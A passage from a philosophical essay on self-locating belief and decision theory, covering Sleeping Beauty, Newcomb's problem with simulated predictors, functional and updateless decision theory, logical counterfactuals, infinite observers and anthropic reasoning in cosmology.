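A policy's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities that it assigns to actions. Tewolde and colleagues show that the policies that pass the CDT test are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of this polynomial, where no small permitted change brings a first-order improvement. These points include the global maximum, but also lower local maxima and local minima. "Always B" is a lower local maximum, and choosing A a quarter of the time is a local minimum.

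This gives the credences a practical use. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm finds it quickly in every case. Finding a policy that passes the test to a given precision is complete for continuous local search, a class of problems one can approach by making small improvements until none is left. An agent who can't compare every policy could start with a reasonable one, work out her credences and use them to improve her choices step by step. She might end up with a policy that passes the test but isn't the best.

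Some games with several forgetful players have no equilibrium of the usual kind, so it isn't obvious that every such game has policies that pass the test. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several forgetful players and proves that every finite one has at least one equilibrium in the modified sense.

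### Newcomb's problem with simulated copies

In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see whether box B contains $1,000,000 or nothing. A follower of CDT normally takes both boxes, because her choice can't change what the predictor has already put there. But suppose the predictor predicted her choice by simulating her, and the simulation can't tell that it is one. Then, when she faces the boxes, she might be the simulation, in which case her choice would cause the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

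With a perfect predictor there is one simulation and one real agent, so her credence in each is 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If she is the real agent, it is worth $1,000 less. Cooper and colleagues calculate the advantage of taking one box as

$$\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\times 1{,}000=\$499{,}500$$

She takes one box for purely causal reasons. The policy of taking one box, judged in advance, is worth $999,000 more than the policy of taking both. This is twice the $499,500 advantage at a single decision point, because there are two decision points.

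Cooper and colleagues then consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 in advance, and taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. They model this predictor as someone who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she fills box B with probability ½. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. An agent who takes one box then finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4, which matches the predictor's 75% accuracy.

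This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4. Both take one box, because the thirder expects to gain about $332,667 by doing so and the halfer expects to gain $249,250. Multiplying the thirder's figure by 3/2 gives $499,000, which is exactly the difference in expected payoff between the two policies.

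The thirder and the halfer would choose differently if box B could contain only $2,500. The expected value in advance would then be $1,875 for taking one box and $1,625 for taking both. The thirder calculates the gain from taking one box rather than both as 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about +$167, and still takes one box. The halfer calculates it as 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125 and takes both.

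These results depend on the simulation wanting the real agent to have the money. A simulation that cared only about its own experiences would have no reason to give up $1,000 so that the real agent could get $1 million. Cooper and colleagues avoid this issue by giving each outcome a single utility, whoever causes it.

They also suggest that an agent could reason this way even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. Perhaps whether she should identify with something depends only on how it behaves, in which case a prediction that always matches her choice would count as a copy of her. This is much bolder than the claim about simulations. A predictor might use a brain scan or a questionnaire, and it is hard to see how an agent facing two boxes could be unsure whether she was the result of a questionnaire.

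Some followers of CDT will also object to the goal. Suppose the predictor based the prediction on the agent's genes at birth. No commitment she made as an adult would affect what is in the box, so even in advance a follower of CDT would plan to take both. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this. They evaluate a policy as a follower of EDT would, by the outcome to expect given that the agent has that policy. So they are looking for beliefs that would lead a follower of CDT to choose what EDT recommends in advance.

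### Agents who are only similar

A prediction may depend on a policy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues imagine two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, after taking a drug that stops her from forming memories. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both sisters cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only Theodora defects and 2 if both defect.

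Suppose first that if Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora does so at each awakening with probability

$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

Theodora acts as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Two awakenings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Generalised Thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 to her. This policy passes the CDT test, but so do always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68, the lowest value possible.

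A finite number of simulations can reproduce only certain polynomials. For the remaining smooth cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a rule that they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. Consider anything whose behavior depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. Suppose the agent moves a small fraction *ε* of the way from her present policy toward always taking action *a*. The rule describes the response of the other party's behavior *F* as

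$$\text{change in }F\approx\varepsilon\,\rho\,\big(\tau(a)-F\big)$$

Together, the weight *ρ* and the behavior *τ*(*a*) must match the strength and direction of the other party's response. The agent multiplies the expected number of times each party acts by its weight, and divides her credence among the parties in proportion to the results. She also assumes that if she is that party and takes *a*, the party behaves according to *τ*(*a*). An exact copy can have a weight of 1 and do whatever she does, which gives Generalised Thirding again.

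In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both awakenings with the same overall probability, and therefore at each one with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). No polynomial equals this square root. Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 at each of her two awakenings. Dorothea's credence that she is herself is then 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Cooperating is therefore better by

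$$\tfrac56\times 0.6-\tfrac16\times 2=\tfrac16$$

so always cooperating, which is the best policy in advance, passes the test.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every policy. The policies that pass are again those that no small change improves to first order, so they always include the best one. If the dependence is continuous but has kinks, one can still approximate it with more and more simulations, and some sequence of policies that pass in the approximations approaches the best policies.

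### The poisoned wine

The method fails when the dependence on the agent's policy is discontinuous. In Cooper and colleagues' example, someone gives the agent a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance at all that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

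Now suppose she expects to follow this policy. The predictor has foreseen it, so the wine is good. If she is the real agent, drinking it this once would gain her 1. If she is the predictor's model, nothing she does matters, because the real agent won't drink the wine. As long as she has some credence that she is real, she prefers to drink, so the best policy fails the test.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable credences can prevent this. They count an agent's credences as reasonable only if she gives some credence to being any exact copy that has a chance of existing, believes that her action makes the same action by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to situations that can't occur under her policy. Without the last condition, she could justify abstaining by worrying that the wine is poisoned, even though her policy guarantees that it isn't.

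In the smooth cases, a small change in policy causes a small change in the prediction, which the agent can represent as a chance that she is the prediction. Here even the smallest change makes the wine deadly. A follower of UDT can still choose a policy, because she compares 0 for never drinking with a negative number for every other policy. Cooper and colleagues also show that their results can fail if copies' choices at different times are not independent once their policies are fixed.

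### Vindication or bookkeeping?

For exact copies, there is a good case that the theorem vindicates the thirder. Generalised Thirding does not depend on what the agent wants, so nobody has adjusted the credences to suit a particular bet. We can also run the argument in reverse to recover them. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that pays *x*₁ after heads, *x*₂ on Monday after tails and *x*₃ on Tuesday after tails, where some of the payments may be negative. On Sunday, always accepting is worth ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃). If her credences on waking are *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and she follows CDT, she values accepting at

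$$c_1x_1+c_2x_2+c_3x_3$$

These two values have the same sign for every possible set of payments only if the three credences are equal. A follower of CDT who never wants to depart from what they judged best on Sunday for such bets must therefore be a thirder.

This argument assumes CDT, though, and a halfer who follows EDT accepts the same bets. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer found that in games where the payoffs add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected winnings as judged in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. But he didn't think this necessarily settled what Beauty should believe.

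On the other reading, the credences are only a way of reproducing a decision already derived from the best policy. The proof divides the effect of a small change in policy among the decision points and defines each one's share of the weight as a probability. Someone who denies that there is any probability that today is Monday can accept the whole proof. They can agree that two-thirds of Beauty's expected awakenings are on Monday, and that CDT gives good advice if she uses this fraction as a credence, without agreeing that it measures how likely today is to be Monday.

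The extension to predictors makes the bookkeeping reading more attractive, because the same predictor can justify different credences. Suppose the predictor who is right 75% of the time always simulates the agent, and then does the opposite of what the simulation indicates a quarter of the time. The probabilities of finding the million are the same as before, but the agent's credence that she is the simulation is now 1/2 instead of 1/3. If she is, taking one box raises the probability that box B is full from 1/4 to 3/4, so its advantage is

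$$\tfrac12\times 500{,}000-\tfrac12\times 1{,}000=\$249{,}500$$

Multiplying by the two decision points gives $499,000 again. If the predictor runs simulations, there is a fact about how often she does so, and the agent can ask which model is right. If she runs none, both models are invented, and neither credence is more accurate than the other. Similarly, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 1/6 with the weights above, but 1/3 with another set that Cooper and colleagues use for the same problem. Both sets lead her to cooperate.

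The extended rule also requires an agent to give credence to being people she can see she isn't. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear shoes of different colors. If each twin considers only the possibility that she is someone wearing shoes like hers, a follower of CDT may defect again, so Cooper and colleagues allow her to give credence to positions with different observations. A twin who sees that her shoes are red must then act as if she might be the one in blue. This is a sensible way to take her sister's likely choice into account, but it can't be a belief about who she is, because she can see which shoes she is wearing.

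## What the policy approach must be given before it yields an answer

Armstrong's theory relies on the probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's utilities, and how decisions are linked. For example, a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma can compare policies without asking whether she might be her sister, but she has to know that her sister will choose as she does. All three inputs are easy to supply when one woman wakes twice and wants money. In other cases, at least one is as contentious as the credence it was supposed to replace.

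### Which systems compute the same function?

Followers of FDT link an agent's decisions to those of her copies, and also to a predictor's model of her or to a stranger who reasons as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, because both displays depend on the same mathematical function. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

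MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is a real fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator computes a different function from ours, but if it means "positive", it computes the same function and only writes the answer differently. We could not tell which description is right by examining the calculators' circuits.

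A commenter on the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replies that the two run the same algorithm, because knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter adds that an agent needs this test only to find instances of herself, and that she doesn't yet know her own output while deciding. This deals with the minus sign, but the test measures evidence, and FDT is supposed to require more. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Knowing that someone will smoke helps you work out whether she has the lesion. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should smoke if she enjoys it, because the lesion does not depend on her decision function.

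Exact copies can also be hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how an agent would recognize her own algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or disguised it. They also describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the opponent matches the agent's choice with probability *m*, the agent's expected payoffs are

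$$\text{cooperate: } 2m\qquad\qquad \text{defect: } m+3(1-m)=3-2m$$

Cooperating is better only if *m* is above 75%. At 80%, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, but at 70% the values swap. She therefore has to know how strong the link is, not just whether it exists. If she looked only for exact copies, she would treat the opponent's choice as independent of her own and defect.

The link can also extend too far. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would much rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If their shared function returned "no children", he would probably never have been born, so, following FDT, he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position would have none and be much happier. A defender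 of FDT could accept this result, as she accepts leaving $1,000 behind in the transparent boxes. Or she could deny that the two men were computing the same function on the same input, but then she would need a rule for deciding when two situations count as the same.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

An agent who knows which systems share her function must still work out what would follow from each possible output. If her function returns "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so by mathematical necessity, so its returning "defect" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. To compare her options, she must suppose something that could not be true and ask what else would be different, which is known as the problem of logical counterfactuals.

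One approach relies on proofs. In a version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe, an agent looks for a proof that some policy leads to the best possible outcome, then for a proof that some policy leads to the second best, and so on, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. This method can fail because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose we use it to find the best option for a program that always returns "low", which pays 1, when "medium" would pay 2 and "high" would pay 3. We can prove that the program does not return "medium", so in standard logic we can also prove that if it returns "medium", the payoff is 3. The method may therefore recommend "medium".

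An agent who uses the method on herself avoids this mistake. If she could prove that she would not adopt a policy, she would adopt it, so no such proof can exist as long as arithmetic is consistent. But she can choose well only if there are proofs about the outcomes of her policies, and such proofs often don't exist when the outcome involves chance.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in 2018. He points out that when mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, they do it to derive a contradiction. Followers of FDT who reason the same way can conclude that if their function returned "take both boxes", box B would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

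He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would stay coherent. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing the falsehood, but basic arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of some claims while rejecting what follows from them. Finally, he asks whether she can hold fixed what her function returns in other problems. If she can't, she might choose an act because of the benefits of choosing a different act in a different problem.

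Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Agents also only need to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded, and people do this fairly well. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares similarly hold that the classic decision problems don't require a full theory of logical counterfactuals, though fully specifying FDT does.

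The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring. Because nobody has proved the conjecture, they can take seriously the possibility that it is false. But an agent who understands her own decision function well enough to know its output is more like a mathematician who has already seen the proof.

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents can avoid the problem. The phrase "my decision function" can refer to different functions in different possible worlds, just as "the mayor" can refer to different people. So "my decision function returned 'defect'" could have been true, because I could have decided by some other function. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she uses and would remain certain of it whatever it returned. Kocurek thinks this rarely describes humans but may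 describe artificial agents with access to their own source code. Schwarz had also wondered why an agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option.

For the remaining cases, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The rules of probability still hold for those words as the theorist uses them, so the agent's probabilities can remain coherent. But the number of possible reinterpretations is vast, and Kocurek acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory.

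Beauty needs only the ordinary supposition, because if she were the kind of person who buys the coupon on waking, she would buy it at both awakenings. The same supposition works for two copies of one person, since both would have been different if the original had been. It works less well for the distant strangers that FDT is supposed to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that humans and aliens might independently adopt the same decision theory. But if a human had been the kind of person who defects, that presumably would not have changed an alien who happens to reason as she does. We seem to need the impossible supposition again to treat the two as linked.

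### Agents who are almost alike

Armstrong takes a different approach to agents who aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, whenever both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. For example, two identical agents who believe they will decide alike act on this belief in the same way, so they do decide alike. If they believe they will decide differently, they still act in the same way, so their belief is false.

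A follower of ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then chooses whatever is best given that linking and the probabilities of the possible worlds.

In Armstrong's example, Beauty gives all her winnings to a cause, so she would normally pay up to 66.7p for the coupon. But each time she wakes, there is an independent 50% chance that she values the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its color. She gets nothing from her other self's enjoyment of the color. The two awakened agents may therefore differ, but both will buy if the price is below 66.7p and neither will if it is above 71.7p, so at those prices they can still treat their decisions as linked.

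Within this price range, the agents can't simply assume that they will agree. Suppose the coupon costs 68p and both assume this. An agent who doesn't care about the color values buying at 1 − 1.5 × 0.68 = −£0.02, so she refuses. For an agent who likes the color, the extra 5p raises this to +£0.03, so she buys. If their tastes differ, their decisions differ too, and the assumption was false. If they don't assume agreement, each can count on only her own purchase, which is worth ½ − 0.68 = −£0.18, or −£0.13 with the extra 5p. Neither buys, so they do act alike, but only because neither assumed they would.

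Armstrong would like to extend cooperation to these prices, but agents with different tastes may prefer different linkings. He also asks whether they should choose a linking before or after they discover their tastes. The timing can change what they do. Suppose an agent who doesn't yet know her taste considers the rule "buy if you like the color" at a price of 68p. If everyone follows it, the cause loses 1p on average, but she has a 50% chance of an extra 5p, so the rule is worth 1.5p to her. Agents who agree on it in advance will buy some coupons they would refuse if they waited.

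Identical agents who follow the same strategy can't gain at each other's expense. Different agents can, so different agents have to bargain over how to share the benefits of cooperation. Armstrong says that ADT is incomplete without an agreed way to divide these benefits, and assumes that there is one.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that shows how much this leaves out. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. Identical copies should both write 5. But suppose a human plays against a follower of UDT who can simulate her perfectly. The human writes 9, expecting her opponent to foresee this, and the opponent does and writes 1, so the better predictor gets the smaller share. If both players write 9, they get nothing. The world probabilities don't help, since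 the game involves no chance event.

### Odds from which standpoint?

A follower of UDT uses the probabilities she held before observing anything. Beauty has used Sunday's odds, but by Sunday she has already observed a great deal. Suppose that on Saturday she tested the coin and found that it lands heads 70% of the time, when it could equally well have turned out to land tails 70% of the time. Judged on Sunday, always buying the coupon is worth

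$$0.3\times 2(1-x)-0.7x=0.6-1.3x$$

so she should pay up to about 46p. Judged on Friday, buying after this test result adds half as much to the value of her policy, because the result had a probability of 1/2. The highest acceptable price is the same. It doesn't matter which day she starts from, because what she would have done after the other result has no effect on what happens after this one. She can also ignore any world in which she never wakes, since every policy has the same outcome there.

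The starting point matters when someone's reward in one case depends on what she would do in another, as in Nesov's counterfactual mugging. If the mugging uses a coin, "before the toss" is a clear standpoint. If it uses a binary digit of pi, there was never a time when the digit could have turned out differently. Someone who can't calculate the digit gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, while a better reasoner may already know the digit, though neither has learned anything by observing the world.

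Yudkowsky's original version of the green rooms used such a digit, with 1 in place of heads. Someone who starts from 1/2 says no, but someone who already knows that the digit is 1 says yes, for a total gain of $12. The person who starts from 1/2 can still use what she later works out, because a policy can include a calculation. If she has time to find the digit after waking, the policy "calculate it, and say yes only if it is 1" is worth ½ × 12 = $6, more than always saying no.

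The conflict appears when a predictor rewards people for ignoring their calculations. Suppose she asks you for $100 if the digit is 1. If it is 0, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicted that you would have paid on finding that it was 1. You calculate the digit and get 1. If you use the probability of 1/2 that you gave each digit before calculating, paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. For someone who already knew the digit, paying loses $100. The instruction to use the odds held before any observation doesn't determine which calculation to use. You could try to set aside your mathematical knowledge too, but you would still need enough arithmetic to compare the payoffs.

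With a coin, someone who pays can think of the other outcome as a way the world might have gone. Modal realists hold that all possible worlds exist, so on their view somebody like her really does receive the money. But there is no possible world in which that digit of pi is 0. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another LessWrong post, says that ignoring empirical observations fits well with views like modal realism, but that it is unclear what view of reality would support ignoring mathematical facts.

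One could defend starting from 1/2 by imagining a long series of similar offers, each about a different digit. About half the binary digits of pi appear to be 0, so someone who always pays will do well over the series. This is a good reason to pay if she expects such a series, but it doesn't show she should pay if there will only be one offer.

### The number of copies as a question of value

The policy calculation doesn't use the number of copies to assign a credence. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare, however, she still has to know how many people there are. Suppose that after heads the machine creates one ordinary person, and after tails it creates one whose brain is a sheet of double thickness, like those Yudkowsky imagined. A coupon costs *x* units of happiness and provides 1 unit after tails. If the double sheet contains *n* minds that each feel the full effect, buying is worth

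$$\tfrac12 n(1-x)-\tfrac12x$$

and the highest acceptable price is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 1/2 if there is one mind and 2/3 if there are two. It is also the credence in tails that SIA would give, so the dispute about counting has exactly the same effect in either calculation.

If the buyer is unsure how many minds the sheet contains and gives equal weight to one and two, she can use the average of 1.5 and pay up to 0.6. This is reasonable if there is a fact about the number that she doesn't know. If there is no such fact, it is hard to say what her probability of 1/2 is a probability of. The same problem arises for someone who adds up the happiness of programs that later merge.

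An agent who only wants paperclips doesn't have to decide how many people a double brain contains. An agent who adds up happiness could also avoid that decision by directly deciding how much the double brain matters. But how much it matters is an ethical question, and knowing that the coin is fair doesn't help her answer it.

### Infinitely many observers

Armstrong points out that SIA fails whenever the expected number of observers is infinite. This can happen even if every possible world contains finitely many. Suppose there is a probability of 1/2 that the world contains 2 observers, 1/4 that it contains 4, 1/8 that it contains 8, and so on. The expected number is

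$$\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac18\times8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots$$

which is infinite. Each world is half as likely as the one before but contains twice as many observers, so SIA gives them all the same weight. But no set of equal credences in infinitely many worlds can add up to 1. SSA still works here, because each world keeps its ordinary probability. It fails when a single world contains infinitely many observers, since a credence can't be divided equally among infinitely many possibilities.

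Armstrong claims that ADT works exactly as it does with finitely many agents if the agents have bounded utilities or finitely many options. Bounded utilities guarantee that every policy has a finite expected utility, because an average of numbers between two limits lies between them, but they don't guarantee that there is a best policy. If an agent can name any positive whole number *k* and receives a utility of 1 − 1/*k*, she could always have done better by naming a larger number.

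The limit must also apply to the value of the whole outcome. If each person can gain at most one unit of happiness but there are infinitely many people, the total has no upper limit. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness can therefore meet this condition only by changing what she values, for instance by caring less about each additional person once there are very many.

Having finitely many options does not guarantee an answer either. Suppose that one copy exists after heads and infinitely many after tails, and that each copy can buy one of two coupons. One costs 10p, the other 90p, and both pay £1 after tails. An agent who adds up all the copies' winnings gives both coupons an infinite expected value. She can tell that buying either is better than buying neither, but the totals give her no reason to choose the cheaper one.

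She could add a rule that one option is better than another if it leaves every copy better off. This selects the cheaper coupon. The rule doesn't help with an offer that gives £2 to every copy in an odd-numbered room and takes £1 from every copy in an even-numbered room. If she groups each winner with one loser, every group gains £1 and the total grows without limit. If she groups each winner with three losers, every group loses £1 and the total falls without limit. Both groupings include every copy exactly once, so accepting has no defined total, even though she must either accept or refuse.

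Armstrong is correct in his more cautious claim that ADT can apply in some situations where SIA and SSA both fail. A psychologically selfish agent gains 1 − *x* after tails however many copies exist, so she can still pay up to 1/2 for Armstrong's coupon. ADT also works for an agent who serves a cause with a limited goal. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the issue by assuming that utilities are bounded so that every expected value is finite.

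### Which puzzles supply the inputs?

The absent-minded driver problem includes everything the calculation needs, and so does the Sleeping Beauty problem with money, provided that Beauty wants to maximize her total winnings. Several of the other puzzles leave something out.

| Puzzle | Link between decisions | Starting odds | Value of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty, for total winnings | Same person in the same state | Fair coin | Given |
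| Absent-minded driver | Same person in the same state | None needed | Given |
| Green rooms with a coin | Identical copies | Fair coin | Given, if all copies count equally |
| Incubator | Identical copies | Fair coin | Depends on how the copies value each other |
| Presumptuous Philosopher | Identical by assumption | Equal by assumption | Depends on how the philosophers value each other |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar stranger | Missing | None needed | Given |
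| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi | Given by the predictor's accuracy | Disputed | Given |
| Yudkowsky's lottery with merging copies | Identical copies | Known odds | Depends on how copies count |

A self-locating credence would fill some of these gaps but not others. In the incubator case, a selfish person who compares policies must decide whether to count the losses of someone who might have existed in her place. A selfish thirder who follows CDT can price the bet in front of her without deciding this. In Yudkowsky's lottery, however, the thirder also needs to know the number of copies, because her credence under SIA depends on it.

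## Whether probabilities are still needed for prediction and science

The strongest case for keeping self-locating credences is that scientists need them to predict what they will see and to judge theories by those predictions, however well a policy handles choices. For example, the best policy determines what Beauty should pay for a coupon, but not how surprised she should be if she looks at a calendar and sees that it is Tuesday.

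If a million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of them gets 20 heads, so news that somebody did is hardly evidence that the coins are double-headed. If you get 20 heads yourself, you have very strong evidence that they are, because a fair coin does this only about once in a million attempts. In a large enough universe, every possible result of every experiment happens to somebody. To test a theory there, you need to know how likely you were to get your result, and this seems to depend on which observer you are.

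### Testing a theory from inside the universe

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, make this case for cosmology. A complete cosmological theory would give a probability for each possible universe. They call these third-person probabilities, because someone viewing the whole universe from outside could use them. Armstrong's calculation uses these as its world probabilities. But to update her credence in a theory, a physicist needs to know how probable the theory made her own data, which they call a first-person probability.

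To get from one to the other, they define an observer's subjective state as everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at a given instant. She should then make predictions as if someone had picked her present instant at random from all those in the same subjective state, across all the universes the theory allows. Let *n*(*w*) be the number of such instants in universe *w*, and *m*(*w*) the number of these for which some claim is true. The first-person probability of the claim is

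$$\frac{\sum_w P(w)\,m(w)}{\sum_w P(w)\,n(w)}$$

In their example, a theory gives one universe a probability of 1/3 and another a probability of 2/3. The first contains one observer in your subjective state, and she will have a heart attack within a day. The second contains two, of whom one will. Your probability of a heart attack is

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times1}{\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times2}=\frac{1}{5/3}=60\%$$

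A halfer would get 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%.

Azhar and colleagues derive the extra weight for crowded universes by generalizing Elga's argument. Suppose two universes are equally probable, one contains a million observers like you and the other only one, and the observers in each are numbered. If you learned that you were number 1, you should think the universes equally likely, since each contains exactly one number 1. But if you are in the crowded universe, you are equally likely to have any of the million numbers. So until you learn your number, the crowded universe is a million times more likely. Azhar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them thirders. Lewis would reject the step about number 1, just as he rejected Elga's comparison for Monday.

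They nevertheless deny SIA to avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. They weight universes by their number of observers only within a single theory, and leave the prior credences in rival theories unchanged. Their results therefore depend heavily on what counts as one theory. If a single theory implies that a chance event at the beginning of time produced either one observer or a million, the universe with a million becomes a million times more likely. But two equally plausible rival theories that predict one observer and a million, respectively, stay equally plausible.

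Their other argument for the rule is that it maximizes the expected share of observers who reach correct conclusions. In an example they borrow from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin, everyone at a conference wears a hat they can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If everyone bets on white, 80% win, but random guesses would win only half the time. This is a good reason to treat yourself as typical within one universe. It doesn't show how to weigh universes with different numbers of people, because counting correct observers already favors those with more people, much as calibration per awakening favors the thirder.

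The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki rejected the assumption that we are typical. In 2007 they argued that nothing selected us at random, and that we know only that our data exist at least once somewhere. They accepted that this limits what we can learn. For example, a universe might go through endless cycles, each red or blue. According to one theory all the cycles are red, and according to another only a small fraction are, but still infinitely many. If we see red, we learn nothing about which theory is true, since both imply that someone sees red.

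They later proposed testing a theory together with an explicit assumption about where in the universe we are likely to be. Azhar and colleagues reply that this lets almost any theory pass. If a theory implies that the cosmic background radiation differs nearly everywhere from the temperature we measure, we could assume that we live in one of the rare places where it matches. They add that nobody defends a theory in an ordinary laboratory by claiming to be an extremely unusual experimenter.

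They also consider the objection that an observer who doesn't know which observer she is should admit that she doesn't know the probabilities. They answer that we sometimes have to judge anyway, as when a tornado approaches and we must decide which way to run. This is their weakest reply to someone like Armstrong, since running from a tornado is a decision, and he can choose a policy for it. The red and blue cycles are harder for him, because a physicist who sees red may have nothing to decide and only want to know which theory is true.

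Under the rule, someone who believes a theory in which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary people in the same subjective state should expect to be one of those brains and to see her surroundings dissolve almost at once. Azhar and colleagues think we should set such theories aside because if one were true, we would almost certainly be unable to do science. They don't claim that our survival refutes these theories, since a brain formed by chance couldn't trust its memory of having survived. An agent choosing a policy can reach the same practical advice more simply. She can ignore brains that are about to dissolve because they can't carry out any plan, though this isn't evidence against the theory either.

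### Conditioning on somebody's memories

It may be possible to test theories without self-locating credences. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes that you treat as evidence the fact that someone in the universe has exactly your memories, including the trivial ones, and ignore the fact that this person is you. "Someone has these memories" is an ordinary claim about the world, so a person who thinks that "today is Monday" has no probability can still use it.

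Neal imagines that you take part in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as likely as one. This seems wrong, because you had to get some sequence and it shouldn't matter which. If you condition on all your memories instead, the answer no longer depends on what you tossed. The chance *ε* that any given subject has exactly those memories is tiny, so the chance that at least one of *n* subjects has them is very close to *nε*. Twenty subjects are therefore 20 times as likely as one, as SIA implies.

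The same method works for Beauty if her awakenings differ in small details, such as the sounds she hears. Let *ε* be the chance that a given awakening has exactly the details she notices. Somebody has her present experience with probability *ε* after heads and 1 − (1 − *ε*)² after tails, so her credence in heads should be

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{3-\varepsilon}$$

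This is practically 1/3 when *ε* is tiny, and exactly 1/2 if the awakenings can't differ at all.

The method therefore works only if observers can be distinguished by their memories. Neal restricts it to universes that are unlikely to contain two people with exactly the same memories, and warns against drawing conclusions from more fantastic cases. Cosmologists who study very large universes can't accept this limit. If a universe is so large that someone with your memories is certain to exist under either theory, the method can't distinguish the theories, as in Hartle and Srednicki's example of endless cycles.

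Armstrong objects that the method is inconsistent over time. In his LessWrong post *Anthropics*, he considers copies who each watch their own string of random bits. Their credence that there are many copies drifts upward whichever bits they see. If there is either one copy of you or 1,000, with equal probability, you can be sure in advance that your credence in 1,000 will rise from 1/2 to about 99.9%. If the copies then forget everything except the last bit, your credence falls to about 2/3.

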